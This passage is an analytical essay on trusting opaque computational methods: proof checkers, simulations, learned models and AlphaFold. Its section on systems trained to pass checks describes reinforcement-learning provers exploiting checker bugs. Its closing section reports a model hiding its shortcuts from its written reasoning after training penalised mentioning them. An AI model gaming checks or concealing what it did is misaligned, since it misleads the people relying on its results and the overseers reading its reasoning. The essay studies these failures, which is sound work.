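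Repeating a check does not help when the error is systematic. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Epistemology and the Philosophy of Mathematics* pointed out that a program with a bug that makes it accept a certain bad proof will accept that proof on every run. A proof assistant's kernel has no soundness error in the probabilistic sense, because either some false proof gets past it or none does. If one does, a long enough search may find it, as the Collatz disproof showed.

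By contrast, FunSearch's pair check on its 512 points is exact, so a correctly written checking program cannot accept an invalid set, no matter how many sets the language model generates.

### Systems trained to pass

The 63 percent figure holds only if the machine's bad candidates are independent of one another and of the check's weaknesses. Training removes that independence. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train systems to write proofs, a program rewards each output that passes the check and adjusts the network's weights to make similar outputs more likely. Because the program has only the check's verdict, it also rewards incorrect outputs that pass.

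Suppose that only 11 of an untrained system's first 10,000 outputs pass a check, and that 10 of those 11, or about 91 percent, are correct. Training reinforces both the correct and the incorrect kind of passing output. If the incorrect kind is easier to produce, the system might end up producing it three times out of four and correct outputs the rest of the time. Its pass rate would rise from about 0.1 percent to 100 percent, while the share of passing outputs that are correct would fall from 91 percent to 25 percent.

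Nobody has to intend this, and the system needs no concept of cheating. But the check's old error rate described the mistakes of an untrained source, so it no longer applies. People who rely on the verdict need a bound that holds whatever the source does, even if they have no reason to think the source dishonest. (The same thing happens when developers keep adjusting a predictive model to do well on one set of test cases.)

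Checks on AI-written proofs have had such weaknesses. Developers compare proof-writing AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks, in 13 versions with about 10,000 problems. Their software raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases it also produced a machine-checkable demonstration of the fault, such as a counterexample to the statement. Many problems appear in several versions, so these figures are not error rates.

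Some faults in benchmark problems raise scores and others lower them. If a problem's assumptions contradict each other, a system can prove the conclusion without solving the intended problem. If the statement is false, no system can validly prove it. One benchmark, for example, gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The source had swapped x and u, and the left side should be u + x√3. For the solution x = 0, y = 1, the faulty version would make √3 a power of 2 + √3, which it is not.

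Other faults were in the software around the kernel. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a system trained by reinforcement learning, passed because of a bug in older versions of Lean that the developers have since fixed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect systems trained this way to exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are not much evidence for such a general claim, but anyone designing a check would be prudent to assume it is true.

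The Lean developers make a similar assumption. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For everyday work with honest authors, a mark in the editor is enough. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends a program called Comparator. A person writes the statement separately, and Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes a recheck by the kernel that the submitter cannot tamper with.

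*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator to score five AI systems on 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and the other four scored zero. Although users still have to trust the Comparator program itself, these low scores are at least mild evidence that the procedure is hard to fool, because an easy way to get false proofs accepted could have produced much higher scores.

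Developers can also keep one checker out of training. If they reward a system for satisfying one kernel, checking its output with a separately written, held-out kernel gives better evidence than running the first kernel again, provided the two do not share a bug. The held-out kernel works somewhat like the secret coin in the graph example, because training cannot adapt the system to verdicts it never received.

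Adamczewski and Bloom also quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Readers need the number of failures to judge how capable a system is. They may also need it to judge a particular theorem, depending on the check. If no false proof can get past the kernel, a proof found on the millionth attempt is as good as one found on the first. But if the check wrongly passes one bad proof in 10,000, a reader who does not know the number of attempts cannot tell whether a pass justifies 99.99 percent confidence or 61 percent.

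## Trusting a method by its record: simulations and learned models

Few scientific results come with a proof that a kernel could check. If a simulation predicts that a bridge will sway dangerously in a storm, engineers have only the prediction and what they know about the simulation. They may still have good reason to believe the prediction, depending on how they have tested the simulation and how often similar ones have been right.

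### Verification and validation

Modellers test a simulation through verification and validation. They verify it by checking whether the computer has solved the model's equations correctly, and validate it by checking whether those equations describe the real system well enough for the simulation's purpose.

Suppose a modeller assumes that a tank leaks at a rate proportional to the water left in it, starting at one tankful per hour. The computer treats the rate as constant within each time step. With 10 steps of six minutes, the tank is 34.87 percent full after an hour. With 20 steps the answer is 35.85 percent, and with 40 it is 36.32 percent. The first change is 0.98 percentage points and the second is 0.47, about half as much. If the changes keep halving, the remaining ones add up to another 0.47, so the answer should settle at about 36.79 percent, which matches the exact solution, 1/e.

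The modeller did not need the exact solution for this check, which matters because people mostly run simulations when nobody has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it probably the most important of the indirect checks. Modellers also compare their programs' results with exact solutions in the simple cases that have them, and check separately that the code carries out the intended procedure.

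None of this verification would reveal that the modeller's assumption is wrong. Water leaves through a hole at a speed proportional to the square root of the water's depth, so a straight-sided tank that starts leaking at the same rate is only 25 percent full after an hour. Measuring the depth with a ruler would expose the mistake.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek quote the engineers William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano, who divide validation into three parts. Modellers measure how far the model's output is from experimental results, estimate how far off it will be under the intended conditions of use, and decide whether that is accurate enough. The second part is usually the hardest. After five minutes, the wrong rule for the tank gives a result less than 0.2 percentage points from the right one. A modeller who had measured only those five minutes would probably accept the wrong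 rule, and its result would be almost 12 points off by the end of the hour.

### How techniques earn credibility

Scientists often run simulations because they cannot make the measurements that validation needs. Eric Winsberg, who doubts that anyone can cleanly separate validation from verification, thinks this is typical. In his account, modellers start from an accepted theory and apply it to a particular case by adding approximations, programming tricks and deliberate fictions that the theory does not supply. They cannot fully check the result against observation.

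Winsberg draws on Ian Hacking's work on experiments to explain why people may believe such results. Hacking held that instruments and laboratory methods can develop independently of theory and survive large changes in it. Winsberg thinks modelling techniques gain credibility in the same way, through long and successful use.

One of his examples is artificial viscosity. A shock wave in air is far thinner than the cells into which a simulation divides space, and a program that tries to represent the sudden jump tends to produce false ripples. Since 1950, modellers have avoided this by treating the fluid as much more viscous than it is, which spreads the shock over several cells. They know the assumption is false, but they use the technique because it has given good answers in many problems where they could check them.

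Newman (2015), in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*, objects that the history behind a local fix is "in no sense a credential of the model". The objection is right if that history shows only that the fix is old. Long use is evidence that a technique is reliable only if the technique had chances to fail and somebody would have noticed a failure.

A method's good record can also depend on conditions that later change. Software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, blames poor testing, cryptic error messages and the lack of any backup if the software failed. The manufacturer had reused code from an earlier machine, and that code already contained one of the faults. The fault had done no harm there because the earlier machine had hardware locks that prevented overdoses,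 so the code's good record had depended on those locks.

### Computational reliabilism

Winsberg explains how scientists come to trust a technique, but not why a good record should justify anyone's belief. Durán and Formanek take their answer from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. Goldman later compared this to making coffee. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is only luck. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. Their argument goes roughly like this:

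1. People are justified in believing something if their belief comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs.
2. A process can have this tendency even if nobody can follow all its steps.
3. Some simulations have it.
4. So people can be justified in believing the results of those simulations, even when the simulations are essentially opaque to them.
5. Anyone who claims that a particular simulation is reliable must give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too.

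Goldman's theory needs only the first four steps. Durán and Formanek add the fifth because otherwise the theory could not explain why scientists put so much effort into testing. Suppose a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts from households placed at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, the results are unreliable however good the rest of the program is. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reliable methods ends.

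They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Verification and validation are the strongest, and expert knowledge is the weakest because experts can be idiosyncratic. Another is the record of successes and failures with similar programs, which is close to Winsberg's idea.

The remaining source is robustness, meaning that different models give the same result. Marco Ajelli and colleagues (2010) simulated a flu-like epidemic in Italy with two models, one of individual people and one of regional populations connected by travel. The epidemics peaked at nearly the same time, but the regional model infected 5 to 10 percent more of the population because it left out most of the detail about who meets whom. The agreement on timing is evidence that the timing does not depend on that detail. However, both models used the same starting conditions, so their agreement could not reveal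 a mistake in those conditions.

In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) acknowledge that the theory does not specify how to combine the four sources or in which cases a model is reliable. Scientists can use it to decide what evidence to collect, but not how much is enough.

Learned models, such as neural networks, are harder to fit into this scheme because they have no equations from physics to verify. When Durán extends the theory to them, he groups the evidence into three types: technical performance, connection with established science, and scrutiny by other people through debate, testing and replication. He also insists that reliability is a propensity to give true answers, and that a good record is only evidence of it.

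His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They had more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the probability that it ranks a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one. Durán treats this as being right about 95 percent of the time, which is not quite the same. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent. The original photographs therefore contained some real pattern, but this control could not show whether the pattern was related to crime.

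Durán concludes that nobody is justified in believing the network's verdicts, because nothing in criminology or psychology connects them with crime. A critic could object that he has stopped being a reliabilist. If reliability means giving mostly true answers, an accurate network should qualify whether or not it fits any theory. The best reply is that theory provides evidence about untested cases. Without an explanation of why faces should reveal convictions, we have little reason to expect the pattern to continue in photographs from another source.

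### What a clean record supports

Suppose a method passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The testers can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure support an error rate below 3/*n* at that confidence level. That bound may be enough for someone who needs a single answer of the same kind.

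A record of 300 clean tests is not good enough for a claim that depends on many answers. In Duede and Davey's example, a neural network judges all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's configurations, and the four-colour theorem depends on every one. If the network has an error rate of 1 percent and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes is 0.99¹⁸³⁴, or about one in 100 million. The network may be much better than that, but 300 tests aren't enough to establish that. For a 95 percent chance of getting all 1,834 right, its error rate would have to be below about one in 36,000. Establishing that by testing alone would take about 107,000 clean tests. For a claim about infinitely many cases, no number of tests would be enough.

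The figure of one in 100 million holds only if the network's errors on different cases are independent. At the other extreme, the network might have a 1 percent chance of getting the whole batch wrong and otherwise make no mistakes. The chance of a perfect batch would then be 99 percent. Tests on single cases do not distinguish these possibilities, so anyone who wanted to rely on the whole batch would have to test many batches or learn something about how the network works.

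### Which cases the record covers

A record supports the next answer only if the next case is like those tested. Suppose only 10 of the 300 clean tests were of some rare kind. For that kind, the tests support only the claim that the error rate is below about 26 percent.

The proportions of each kind of case matter even if the method is equally accurate on all of them. About two in five of Wu and Zhang's photographs were of people whom the police wanted or courts had convicted. If their network really did classify 95 percent of each group correctly, about 93 percent of the faces it labelled "criminal" would belong to such people. In a town where only one adult in 100 has a conviction, the figure would be 16 percent. The network's error rate for each group would be the same as in the photographs, but a belief that someone in the town was a criminal, based on the network's label, would usually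 be false.

Acting on a method's answers sometimes changes the cases it is applied to. Durán describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The hospital records supported this rating because doctors had given such patients more intensive care. If doctors had then used the model to decide who could go home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

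Durán accepts that a method may be only locally reliable. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. It had reported successes in the United States, though journalists found many of the company's claims inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. The American record was therefore a poor guide to how doctors elsewhere would judge the system. Their disagreement does not by itself show that the system was less reliable there, since doctors in different countries may reasonably choose different treatments.

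A reliabilist can therefore count only cases similar to the one at hand, so a method can be reliable for some uses even if it fails in others. Buijsman and Durán mention image classifiers that fail when a familiar object is in an unusual pose, but that failure doesn't matter to someone who photographs only upright buses. The reliabilist must then decide how similar the cases have to be. A class that is too wide includes failures that are irrelevant to the present case. If the class contains only the present case, the method is either 100 percent reliable or not reliable at all, and nobody knows which until the correct answer is known. Similarity is also harder to judge for neural networks than for people, because changing a few pixels that nobody would notice can change a network's answer completely.

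I doubt any general rule will settle this. Testers need a class wide enough to contain a useful number of tests, and they need an independent reason to think the differences within it don't matter. Physics often provides that reason for a simulation, but with a learned model, testers may have to test each suspected difference separately.

### Whether reliability can be judged from outside

Computational reliabilists hope to establish that a method is reliable without understanding how it works. John Symons and Jack Horner argued in 2014 that ordinary statistics cannot establish this for software. A typical scientific program has more than 10⁸ possible paths, and errors are not spread randomly over them. Symons and Horner conclude that only testing every path would reveal how the errors are distributed.

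This is more than most users need. The bound of 1 percent from 300 clean tests holds even if all the errors are in one part of the program and the testers don't know which, provided that they draw their cases at random from the same uses people will put the program to. Symons and Horner's point does matter when the uses change. If a beam holds ten tonnes and twenty, an engineer can be confident that it will hold fifteen. But a program can be right at ten and twenty and wrong at fifteen, because different code handles that value.

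Testing from outside is also difficult when failures leave no trace. Creel accepts that a record of success is important, but points to the Large Hadron Collider, where algorithms keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Some physicists there are considering neural networks for this job, and others have called the loss of transparency "a nightmare". If a network threw away the evidence for a new particle, the physicists would never see the failure. They can examine a random sample of the rejected collisions, but it would probably miss very rare events.

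Durán and Formanek can answer that their theory leaves room for people to look inside the algorithm. Their first source does, since somebody usually has to read code to verify it. But this weakens the claim that the evidence is external to the algorithm. The theory establishes only that the *user* does not need to look inside.

Another way to defend the user is to treat simulations like experts. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms, and separately Beisbart, argue that Burge's idea of entitlement also covers simulations. For Barberousse and Vorms, the entitlement comes through a chain from the experts who built the simulation and the mathematics they used.

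Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reject this and argue that trust in simulations should be based on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. People who trust arithmetic still want to know whether a particular accountant is any good. Similarly, competent builders and sound mathematics do not guarantee that a particular program works. Large simulations also tend to combine parts in new ways, so there is often positive reason for doubt.

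This objection succeeds against entitlement but is weaker against computational reliabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unclear whether Durán and Formanek's chain of reliable methods differs from a chain of entitlements. The two do seem to differ, because an entitlement holds until somebody finds contrary evidence, whereas Durán and Formanek want evidence first. This leaves their chain with no obvious end. It could reasonably stop at a comparison with something people can observe for themselves, such as the water level in a tank.

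Newman prefers better software to a theory that excuses opacity. He cites a study of one large commercial system over 17 years and six releases. Faults that involved several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as faults in a single component, and they were six to eight times more likely to persist into the next release. About 80 percent of these multi-component faults were in 20 percent of the components. Design decisions therefore greatly affect how easily people can find and remove errors, and Newman concludes that nobody should take a simulation's results "on trust".

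Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity. Programmers hide the details of one component from the people who work on another, so that nobody has to think about everything at once. Even a well-designed system is therefore partly opaque to everyone who uses it. Newman could accept this, since a person who needs a hidden detail can still look it up.

Newman's advice is good for simulations, but it doesn't help users of neural networks much, because a network can be opaque even if its programmers made no mistakes. He also goes too far in claiming that unless people understand why a simulation departs from past observations, its predictions have "no better standing than mere speculation". A method's errors may have been small for a long time even if nobody can explain them.

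### Hurricanes and the climate in 2100

Hurricane forecasting is a good example because people can check every forecast within days. Google DeepMind's model learned patterns from past weather instead of calculating from the laws of physics. Nobody can follow how it reaches a forecast, but five days later anyone with a satellite image can see where the storm went. According to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes*, the US National Hurricane Center compares its track and intensity forecasts for each storm with what happened.

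The model's record is very good. TechSpot reported that, in early results from the 2025 season, it beat the main American physics-based model, the centre's official forecasts and the consensus models that blend several others. Those results left out the European model, long regarded as the global benchmark, though the data suggested it was unlikely to have done better. After the centre had checked the season's forecasts, The Weather Network also reported that Google's models had performed very well. Google DeepMind (2026) showed in *Nature* that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade. Forecasters at the centre worked on the project, but they could not influence the storm tracks against which the forecasts were judged.

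Google introduced the model in June 2025. Meteorologists use it, like other models, as a guide alongside their own training and experience. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes that complementarity, in which people and an AI system do better together than either does alone, should count as evidence that the team is reliable. The centre's forecasters had not achieved this in the early results for 2025, since they did worse than the model alone even though they could consult it.

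The number of forecasts overstates how much evidence the record contains. The centre issues a new forecast every six hours, but forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together. An average Atlantic season has about 14 named storms, so it provides closer to 14 independent tests than several hundred. Even 14 tests without a failure would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 19 percent. Comparing methods on the same storms helps, because an easy season improves the results of all of them.

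A ship's captain deciding whether to leave port needs one forecast to be roughly right, and the record is excellent evidence for that. The centre has long sized the cone on its maps from its own errors over the previous five years, so that about two thirds of those errors would have fallen inside. The captain can tell from this that storms leave the cone fairly often. If the oceans warm so much that the learned patterns stop working, forecasters will probably notice within a season or two. They should watch more closely after developers retrain the model, because the old record comes from a network with different weights.

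Nobody can check a projection of sea level in 2100 in this way before it matters. Modellers can run a climate model on the past century, but they have often adjusted it to fit that century, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. They can compare a projection from 1990 with the warming since then, but those decades amount to roughly one test, with less warming than many projections for 2100 involve. They can also test some parts of the model against separate experiments. Durán and Formanek accept that climate science, where validation data are scarce, has to rely more on expert knowledge.

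Physics gives these models some support that a record cannot give, because energy will still be conserved in a warmer world. Learned components do not automatically have this support. Buijsman and Durán describe a neural network that Stephan Rasp and colleagues (2018) trained on the output of a detailed physical simulation to replace part of a climate model. It was very accurate under familiar conditions but failed when the researchers made the sea surface more than 4 degrees Celsius warmer. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that the network failed because it did not represent the physical processes that produce clouds and rain. That seems plausible, although the leaking tank shows that an explicit equation can also fail outside its tested range. Rasp and colleagues could discover the failure without waiting for the oceans to warm because they had a physical simulation for comparison.

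## Scientific discoveries made by models nobody can follow

Rasp and colleagues wanted their network to replace part of a climate model, so they needed its output to be right. Scientists who use a network's output only to decide what to investigate next need much less from it. They can accept or reject the resulting ideas on other evidence, so a poor network wastes only their time.

### How people find ideas and how they justify them

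In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which somebody comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people show that it is true. August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring of carbon atoms while dozing by a fire and picturing a snake biting its own tail. Chemists believe in the ring because of separate evidence. For example, replacing any one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with chlorine gives the same compound, as it should if the atoms form a symmetrical ring.

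*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies this distinction to neural networks. If scientists treat a network's output as a finding, they have to evaluate the reasons for it, and opacity prevents them. If they only use the output to suggest a hypothesis, which they then justify by other means, opacity does no harm. Duede thinks philosophers have been more pessimistic than scientists about neural networks because they overlook this second use.

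### A theorem about knots

His main example comes from the mathematics of knots. A knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop moves, as long as it isn't cut. Some invariants come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Another, the signature, is a whole number calculated algebraically, and nobody had connected it with that geometry.

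Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a long list of geometric quantities. According to Duede, it was right about 78 percent of the time on knots it had not been trained on, against 25 percent by chance. The researchers then changed each input slightly and found that three numbers affected the output most. All three describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. One is λ, the length of a loop along the knot. The other two are the real and imaginary parts of μ, a complex number that gives the length and direction of a loop around the string. A second network given only these three numbers did almost as well.

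The mathematicians combined the three into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. It was usually close to twice the signature. For one knot with 12 crossings, the slope is about −18.6 and twice the signature is −16. They conjectured that the gap between the two is at most a fixed multiple of the knot's volume (the volume of the space around it, measured in a curved geometry) plus a constant. Several large datasets supported this.

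The conjecture was false. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explain what goes wrong when somebody keeps twisting three strands of a knot together. If the strands run in the same direction, each full twist changes the slope by about 9 but twice the signature by only about 8. The gap grows by about one per twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. The mathematicians therefore added another quantity, the injectivity radius r, which measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot gets. They proved that for some constant c, every knot of the relevant kind satisfies

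|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

The failed conjecture supports Duede even more strongly than the theorem does. The network had led the mathematicians to a plausible claim that fitted all their data, and they used ordinary mathematics to discover that it was wrong. The network does not appear in the proof of the corrected version.

Duede considers the objection that the network was not really opaque here, because the researchers had measured its response to each input. He replies that measuring the responses only saved time, since they could have found the same three numbers by retraining the network on different combinations of inputs and comparing the results.

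Duede's other example is a network that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the best existing theory. The researchers then found that three known physical quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede argues that geophysicists can justify a theory based on these quantities without knowing whether the network represents them.

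Geophysicists can check the theory only by testing it on real aftershocks, since agreement with the network shows only that the theory resembles the network's output. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported in *Nature* in 2019 that a simple formula based on distance from the fault and average slip along it did at least as well as the network. The new stress quantities may therefore add less than they first seemed to. Geophysicists can also settle that question without understanding the network.

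Duede's argument applies only to claims that scientists later justify. A chemist who tests only the hundred molecules a network ranks highest learns nothing about good ones it ranked low. A network can also suggest so many hypotheses that some false ones pass the tests, just as bad proofs can get past a fallible check if a machine submits enough of them.

### Predicted protein structures

Sometimes a model's output is itself the scientific finding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. Its public database holds more than 200 million predictions, according to *Fold or flop*, and most of those proteins have no experimental structure. Duede himself gives protein folding as a case in which scientists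 cannot evaluate the reasons for a result because the model is opaque.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score is the network's estimate of how well the distances between nearby atoms would match an experimental structure, which it learned to make from proteins with known structures. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold* explains how to read the scores. Above 90, both the chain's backbone and the side chains that branch off it should be right. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is generally right but the side chains are less accurate. Between 50 and 70, the prediction may be wrong, and below 50 the region is disordered or unresolved.

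The score measures confidence only in local structure. Two halves of a protein can each have the right shape and a high score while the angle between them is wrong, so AlphaFold separately estimates the error in the relative position of any two amino acids. To convert scores into probabilities, researchers have to compare them with how often past predictions were correct, because a score of 90 does not mean a 90 percent chance of being right. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (2026) describes a way to do this for the surfaces where proteins meet, and a test that applies the conversion unchanged to a different set of predictions.

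Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with structures that crystallographers had determined using X-rays. They measured errors in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart.

| Confidence score | Median error in backbone position | Share of errors over 2 Å |
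|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score is informative, but even the best predictions are less accurate than experiments. When crystallographers determine the structure of the same protein from two differently packed crystals, the two structures differ by a median of 0.3 Å.

Terwilliger and colleagues also compared predicted side chains in 102 proteins with maps of electron density, which show where the atoms are. About 7 percent of the side chains in regions with moderate to high scores clearly contradicted the map, compared with 2 percent for pairs of crystal structures. The researchers had used AlphaFold predictions to compute the maps, but any bias this introduced would have favoured AlphaFold. If the errors were independent, a drug designer relying on ten side chains around a binding site would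 have about an even chance that at least one was clearly wrong.

They recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking the details by experiment, which puts the predictions back in Duede's context of discovery. They also say that the accuracy a biologist needs depends on the purpose. Distantly related proteins often differ by 2 or 3 Å, so a median error of 1.1 Å may not matter to someone comparing their overall shapes.

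Newer tests have found cases in which a high score means much less. Software that looks for genes in DNA sometimes lists proteins that no organism makes. Orr and Bateman (2026), in *Folding the unfoldable 2*, ran such spurious sequences through AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version. Those of up to 50 amino acids received an average score of about 81, although they should not fold into a stable shape. Above 100 amino acids, the scores separated real proteins from spurious ones quite well. Scores can also be too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* describes regions that score below 70 but appear mostly correct. These are hard to check because experimenters have mostly determined the structures of regions that score highly.

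AlphaFold's accuracy also depends on how familiar the structure is. *The MODNAP benchmark set for modeling ribose-based modified nucleic acid* compared structures published before and after the cutoff date for AlphaFold 3's training data. For chemically modified DNA, the share of predictions within 2 Å fell from 92.7 percent before the cutoff to 25 percent after it, while for complexes of modified RNA and protein it fell only from 96.3 to 93.8 percent. A biologist who knew only the average for all the structures would overestimate AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the newer modified DNA structures.

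*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that AlphaFold 3 tends to give higher scores to proteins that resemble structures available before its cutoff, with a moderate correlation of 0.39. The paper treats this as a sign that the score may not reflect the quality of the prediction, but a good score could also behave this way. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy also rises with similarity to the training data, at least for predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins. The score should therefore be lower for unfamiliar cases, and users need to know whether it falls far enough.

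Duede says that a good test record usually falls short of what most disciplines require, and that for now only transparency could justify treating a network's output as a finding. This is too strict for AlphaFold. A biologist who knows the error rate for each range of confidence scores, and whose protein resembles those in the tests, has the sort of evidence reliabilists ask for. That evidence is good enough for comparing overall shapes but not for placing a particular side chain, for which the biologist needs an experiment more than an explanation of the network.

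### Whether opacity or missing evidence limits understanding

A biologist can have a network's accurate prediction of a protein's structure and still not understand why the protein folds that way. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that the main obstacle to understanding something through a model is "link uncertainty" rather than the model's complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model with the thing it is meant to explain.

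She begins with a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 percent of its neighbours were of the other kind. By the time no coin needed to move, the board was segregated. Schelling had shown how mild preferences *could* segregate a city. Knowing more about the coins' individual moves would not have helped to establish whether they do so in real cities. Researchers found some limited evidence that they do only years later.

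Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them to explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test reveals little. The network may therefore be responding partly to doctors' decisions and not to the causes of disease.
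- The last guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91 percent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network may have been responding to grooming and to how people pose for such photographs.

Since the three networks are similarly opaque, Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot explain why they differ in how much people can learn from them. The comparison shows that evidence about the link matters, but opacity could still be harmful, because people might learn more from all three networks if they were easier to follow.

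Some critics reply that establishing the link often requires knowing how the model works. Sullivan mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. She thinks researchers can usually detect such problems by highlighting the parts of an image that most affect the output. The critics answer that highlighting explains the output for only one image at a time, and that the highlighted parts may be quite different in a similar image. Researchers could also have found the wolf classifier's flaw without looking inside it, by testing it on photographs of dogs in snow, but only if they already suspected that the snow mattered. Looking inside a model is one way to form such suspicions.

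Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan's analogy with Schelling is misleading, because a network that has learned from real data already has an empirical link to its subject. People still don't know what causes the pattern it found, a gap Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty". This seems to describe the dating-website case better. The developers of that network had found a real pattern without knowing what produced it, whereas Schelling was unsure whether his mechanism operated in real cities. Sullivan's practical advice still largely holds, since scientists can reduce either kind of uncertainty with further studies.

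Sullivan has since given opacity a larger role. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that when mistakes would be more harmful, scientists need both stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency about its inferences.

### An enzyme system that resembles CRISPR

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The announcement contains three claims, and each needs different evidence.

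One claim is that the system exists. Other biologists can look up the DNA sequences and see whether the genes are there, but this does not prove that any organism makes the enzymes. Orr and Bateman note that software for finding genes in bacteria is wrong an estimated 1 to 2 percent of the time, which could mean 2 to 5 million spurious entries in one major protein database. Finding the same genes side by side in many distantly related bacteria would make such an error unlikely, and detecting the enzymes in living cells would rule it out.

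As of early October, the system's function was unknown, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Its resemblance to CRISPR suggests experiments but doesn't establish what it does, because related enzymes can do different jobs.

The remaining claim is about why the agents picked this system from the databases. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts.

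Only the claim that the system exists has support from outside the company. If the Copenhagen researchers found it independently, their work is further evidence that it is real, whoever deserves the credit. Biologists can work out the system's function without knowing why the agents chose it, but they would need to know why to judge whether Claude could make similar discoveries unaided, or what the search probably missed.

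### Whether a model can explain itself

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without explaining the prediction, but a language model can write an explanation of its answer. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If these accounts were accurate, they would make the models less opaque.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Training had rewarded reasoning that did not mention shortcuts, whether or not the model had taken any. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what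 models write in their reasoning.

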